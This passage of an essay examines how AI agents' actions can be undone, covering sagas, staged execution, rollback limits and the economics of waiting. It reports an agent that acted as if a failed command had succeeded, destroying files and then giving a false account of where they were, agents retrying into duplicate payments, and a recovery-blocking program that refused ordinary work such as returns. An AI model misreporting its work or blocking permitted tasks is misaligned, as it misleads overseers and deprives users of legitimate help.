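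The guarantee covers only the state between attempts, not what happens during them. While the severity is 30, customers' requests may fail, and undoing the commands later doesn't help those customers. A safe undo also encourages more attempts. The system retried at least once in over 80% of the problems and at least five times in over 30%. Because the severity is based only on alerts, service agreements and capacity, an attempt that fixed the service but leaked its passwords would count as a success.

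Undoing also requires an accurate record of what happened. In the Gemini case that Vanlightly discusses, a user asked the agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent moved each file as if the folder existed, which destroyed the files. When the user asked for them back, the agent looked in the missing folder. An undo agent that relied on the first agent's account would have looked there too. Vanlightly therefore suggests keeping the means of recovery, such as read-only backups and logs that nobody can overwrite, outside the agent.

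### Making amends

The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for jobs that take too long to run as a single transaction. A saga splits the job into steps that take effect immediately and pairs each with a compensating step. If step four fails, the system compensates for step three, then two, then one.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to language-model agents. In its main example, the agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If the return flight is sold out, the system cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight. If those cancellations cost $30, $20, $30 and $200, the traveller loses $280 and has no trip. The Berlin hotel may also have turned away another guest in the meantime, and cancelling the room doesn't make up for that.

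The system needs details such as booking numbers and cancellation deadlines to compensate for a step, and language models can lose track of them. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, a flight delay disrupts a family's plan for Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, wrote a new plan that left the turkey unattended in the oven and cut a one-hour drive to 30 minutes. Chang and Geng's system stores such constraints outside the model and returns to the last saved state before it plans again. But the experiments test only planning, and the system rolls back only a timetable, so they provide no evidence about how often an agent can cancel real bookings.

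An agent may not know whether there is anything to compensate for. If the payment provider doesn't respond to a refund request, the refund may or may not have gone through, and a second request could pay the customer twice. In one set of 960 trials in *UndoBench* (2026), an agent that retried without checking caused a duplicate effect in 40. Checking first helps if the agent can see the result. When the task was to add an entry to a log that the agent couldn't read, an agent that checked first could only stop, so the entry may have been missing.

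Restoring the agent itself can lead it to repeat the damage. If an engineer resets the agent's memory to the moment before it sent the refunds, the agent has no record of them and may send another $8,000. *Always-On Agents* describes attacks that exploit this.

Compensation also gets harder when several agents are active. If a second agent cancels a customer's warranty because of the refund, someone has to restore the warranty as well as reverse the refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) mentions this kind of coordination problem and describes rollback as the part of its design that current systems are furthest from supporting.

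Zhai and colleagues study a related situation where the agent makes no mistake but the user changes the request halfway through. They sort actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. If a completed action conflicts with the new request, compensating for it always involves some loss, and if the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request at all. This follows directly from the definitions, but it means a better model doesn't help at that point. The designer has to change the tools or move the irreversible steps to the end. The shop's agent, for example, should finish checking its list before it sends any money.

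Their algorithm finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and then continues with a new plan. They tested it with DeepSeek-V3 in 1,008 simulated runs across several methods. A separate model rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the changed request | Average quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
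| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Undo from the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know the new request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

The algorithm did about as well as a full restart while discarding less than a tenth as many steps. But the tools were simulated, so no real recipient could act on an email before the correction arrived. Zhai and colleagues prove that rolling back to the earliest conflict is best, but only among rules that undo everything after some point. If an agent books the wrong caterer and then the right train, their rule cancels both, although it would be better to cancel only the caterer.

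The last row shows that undoing the conflicting work doesn't fully make up for learning about the change late. An agent that can delay irreversible steps until the request is settled avoids some of that loss.

### Holding the action back

With staged execution, the agent does all its work, but the system holds every outside effect in a queue until the result passes a check. *Cordon* (2026) sets three conditions for releasing the staged actions. The whole set must fit the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. Every outside effect must still be in the queue, and the changes inside the system must still be recoverable. If the check fails, the system discards the queue and rolls back the internal changes. After release, the system can only keep a record and try to compensate for the outside effects.

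This would help the shop, because a program could compare all 200 names with the sales records of the faulty kettle before any money moved. The check must not depend on the agent's own list, though, or it will repeat the agent's confusion between the two models. In *MMLA* (2026), an agent similarly produces proposals in a sandbox, but an independently governed program decides whether to carry them out. If the check is a person who clicks "approve", staging has the same weaknesses as any other approval prompt.

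Agents can't stage every action. An agent booking a trip needs the airline's confirmation before it knows which night to book the hotel, and an agent that asks a customer a question needs the answer before it can continue. The more a task depends on outside responses, the shorter each stage has to be, and the less reviewing its actions together can reveal.

Delaying commitment works even without a specific check, because it gives people time to notice a problem. If people notice half of the remaining errors each day, they catch 50% of all errors with a one-day delay, 75% with two days and over 99% with a week. The delay doesn't help if nobody looks, as when Knight Capital's staff ignored warning emails.

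### What no rollback reaches

None of these methods can make someone forget what they have learned. A company can still make a leaked password harmless by changing it, but it can't do the same for a patient's leaked diagnosis. A developer also can't recall published model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It can take down the download page, but people who already have the weights can keep, copy and modify them.

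Whether a completed payment can be recovered depends largely on who received it. A regular supplier will probably credit an overpayment to the next invoice, while a fraudster will have withdrawn the cash. After an injury, money can pay for treatment, but it doesn't restore the injured person's health, and nothing can compensate someone who has died. A guarantee that relies on rollback has to exclude such harms or limit them in another way, for example with a cap on payments.

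Fokou writes that no action within the system's "domain of control is truly irreversible". He excludes sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' systems, and recommends human approval for outside actions that can't be undone. Whether the claim is true depends on what "domain" means. If it means everything the saved copies can restore, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular action can be undone.

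The claim is false for the company's own computers. A change to the shop's database may automatically trigger an email that can't be unsent. A saved copy may have expired by the time someone notices the error, and even a perfect copy doesn't make up for the hours the database was missing. The claim works better as a design rule to save a copy before every destructive local change and withhold the change if the copy fails.

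Such copies may also cover only a small part of what agents do. Waghmare and Sufi found that, in recorded agent runs, only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for exact restoration from a private copy. In the harmless runs, saving copies would have avoided one of 1,904 approval requests. A scheme that also covered databases would do better, but it would still not cover bookings, payments or messages.

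Researchers have little data on how well rollback works. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found 27 with a rollback mechanism. These include three different kinds of rollback: restoring the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds after stored data becomes corrupted, how much data is lost, or what resources recovery takes. Far more of the works, 269, deal with retrieving stored information, though the survey isn't a complete census.

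### The value of waiting

If nobody can make an action reversible, the agent or its owner has to decide whether to take it now, later or never. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed such decisions, for example whether to build on unspoiled land. They showed that an irreversible action has a hidden drawback if better information is on the way, because whoever acts now can no longer use that information. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of keeping the choice open in order to learn more.

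Suppose a company can publish the weights of a new model. Publishing now yields a benefit of 6 in the first year. After that year, it will be clear whether the later effects are worth +10 or −14, which are equally likely. These figures include harm to other people.

- If the company publishes now and can't take the weights back, the expected value is 6 + ½ · 10 − ½ · 14 = 4.
- If it waits a year, it loses the 6 but publishes only in the good case, so the expected value is ½ · 10 = 5.
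- If it could publish now and undo the publication in the bad case, the expected value would be 6 + ½ · 10 = 11.

A company that overlooks the option of waiting compares publishing now, worth 4, with never publishing, worth 0, and publishes. Waiting is the better choice because it is worth 5. If the company waited a year and learned nothing, publishing would then have an expected value of −2, so it wouldn't publish, and waiting would have been worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore also 5. The argument doesn't assume that the company dislikes risk, because all the figures are plain averages.

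In this example, the ability to undo raises the value of the best choice from 5 to 11, so the company should be willing to give up as much as 6 to get it. For instance, it could keep the model on its own servers and give customers access that it can shut off at any time. This may well bring smaller benefits than publishing the weights, but it is the better choice as long as the difference is less than 6. The same calculation can justify paying for backups or building a staging queue.

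Irreversibility alone doesn't determine whether to wait. Waiting gives up 6 and avoids a loss of 14 in the bad case, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of the bad case is above 6/14, or about 43%. At 40%, publishing now is worth 6.4 and waiting is worth 6. If the possible loss were 14,000 instead of 14, waiting would be right even at a probability of 0.1%.

### When waiting is the mistake

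Waiting is worth 5 in the example only if the information is certain to arrive and the opportunity is certain to remain. A 25% chance of learning nothing during the year reduces the value of waiting to 3.75, less than the 4 from publishing immediately. A 25% chance that the opportunity disappears, perhaps because a competitor publishes a similar model first, has the same effect. In Heaven or Hell, an agent could wait in front of the doors forever without learning which is which.

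When the only way to learn is to act, a small trial is better than a long wait. The shop's agent could refund five customers first and email them. If several reply that their kettles work, the mistake costs $200 instead of $8,000. A trial like this lowers the stakes of a single step without making anything reversible. It doesn't work for model weights, since sharing them with a few people may be enough to spread them everywhere.

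Doing nothing can be just as irreversible as acting. A doctor who waits for one more test may lose the chance to operate, and a company that delays a security update may have its data stolen. In such cases, a rule of always waiting can lead to the larger permanent loss. The decision has to weigh the options lost by waiting against those lost by acting.

A rule against all irreversible actions would also forbid much ordinary work, such as paying suppliers and answering customers. *POLAR*'s program, which blocks any action without an adequate way to recover, lowered the task scores of the two strongest models in five of six tests. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.383 to 0.173 in the simulated shop. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so some of this loss may have been worthwhile, but the blocked actions included ordinary returns.

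Some actions are useful because nobody can undo them. A seller ships the goods because the buyer can't take the payment back. When a customer asks a company to delete her personal data, keeping a snapshot that could restore it defeats the purpose. The designer has to weigh her privacy against the company's protection from a mistaken deletion. A fixed waiting period is a reasonable compromise, because it allows time to correct a mistake and still ends in permanent deletion.

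An agent may also need to act at once on one step of a task and wait on another. Suppose each faulty kettle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching fire on any given day. With 200 kettles in use, delaying the warning by one day adds about a 2% chance of a fire. A warning sent to the wrong 200 people would mostly cause annoyance, and the shop could send a correction. The agent should therefore email the warning at once, to the buyers of both models if it isn't sure which is faulty. The refunds can wait a day for someone to check the list.
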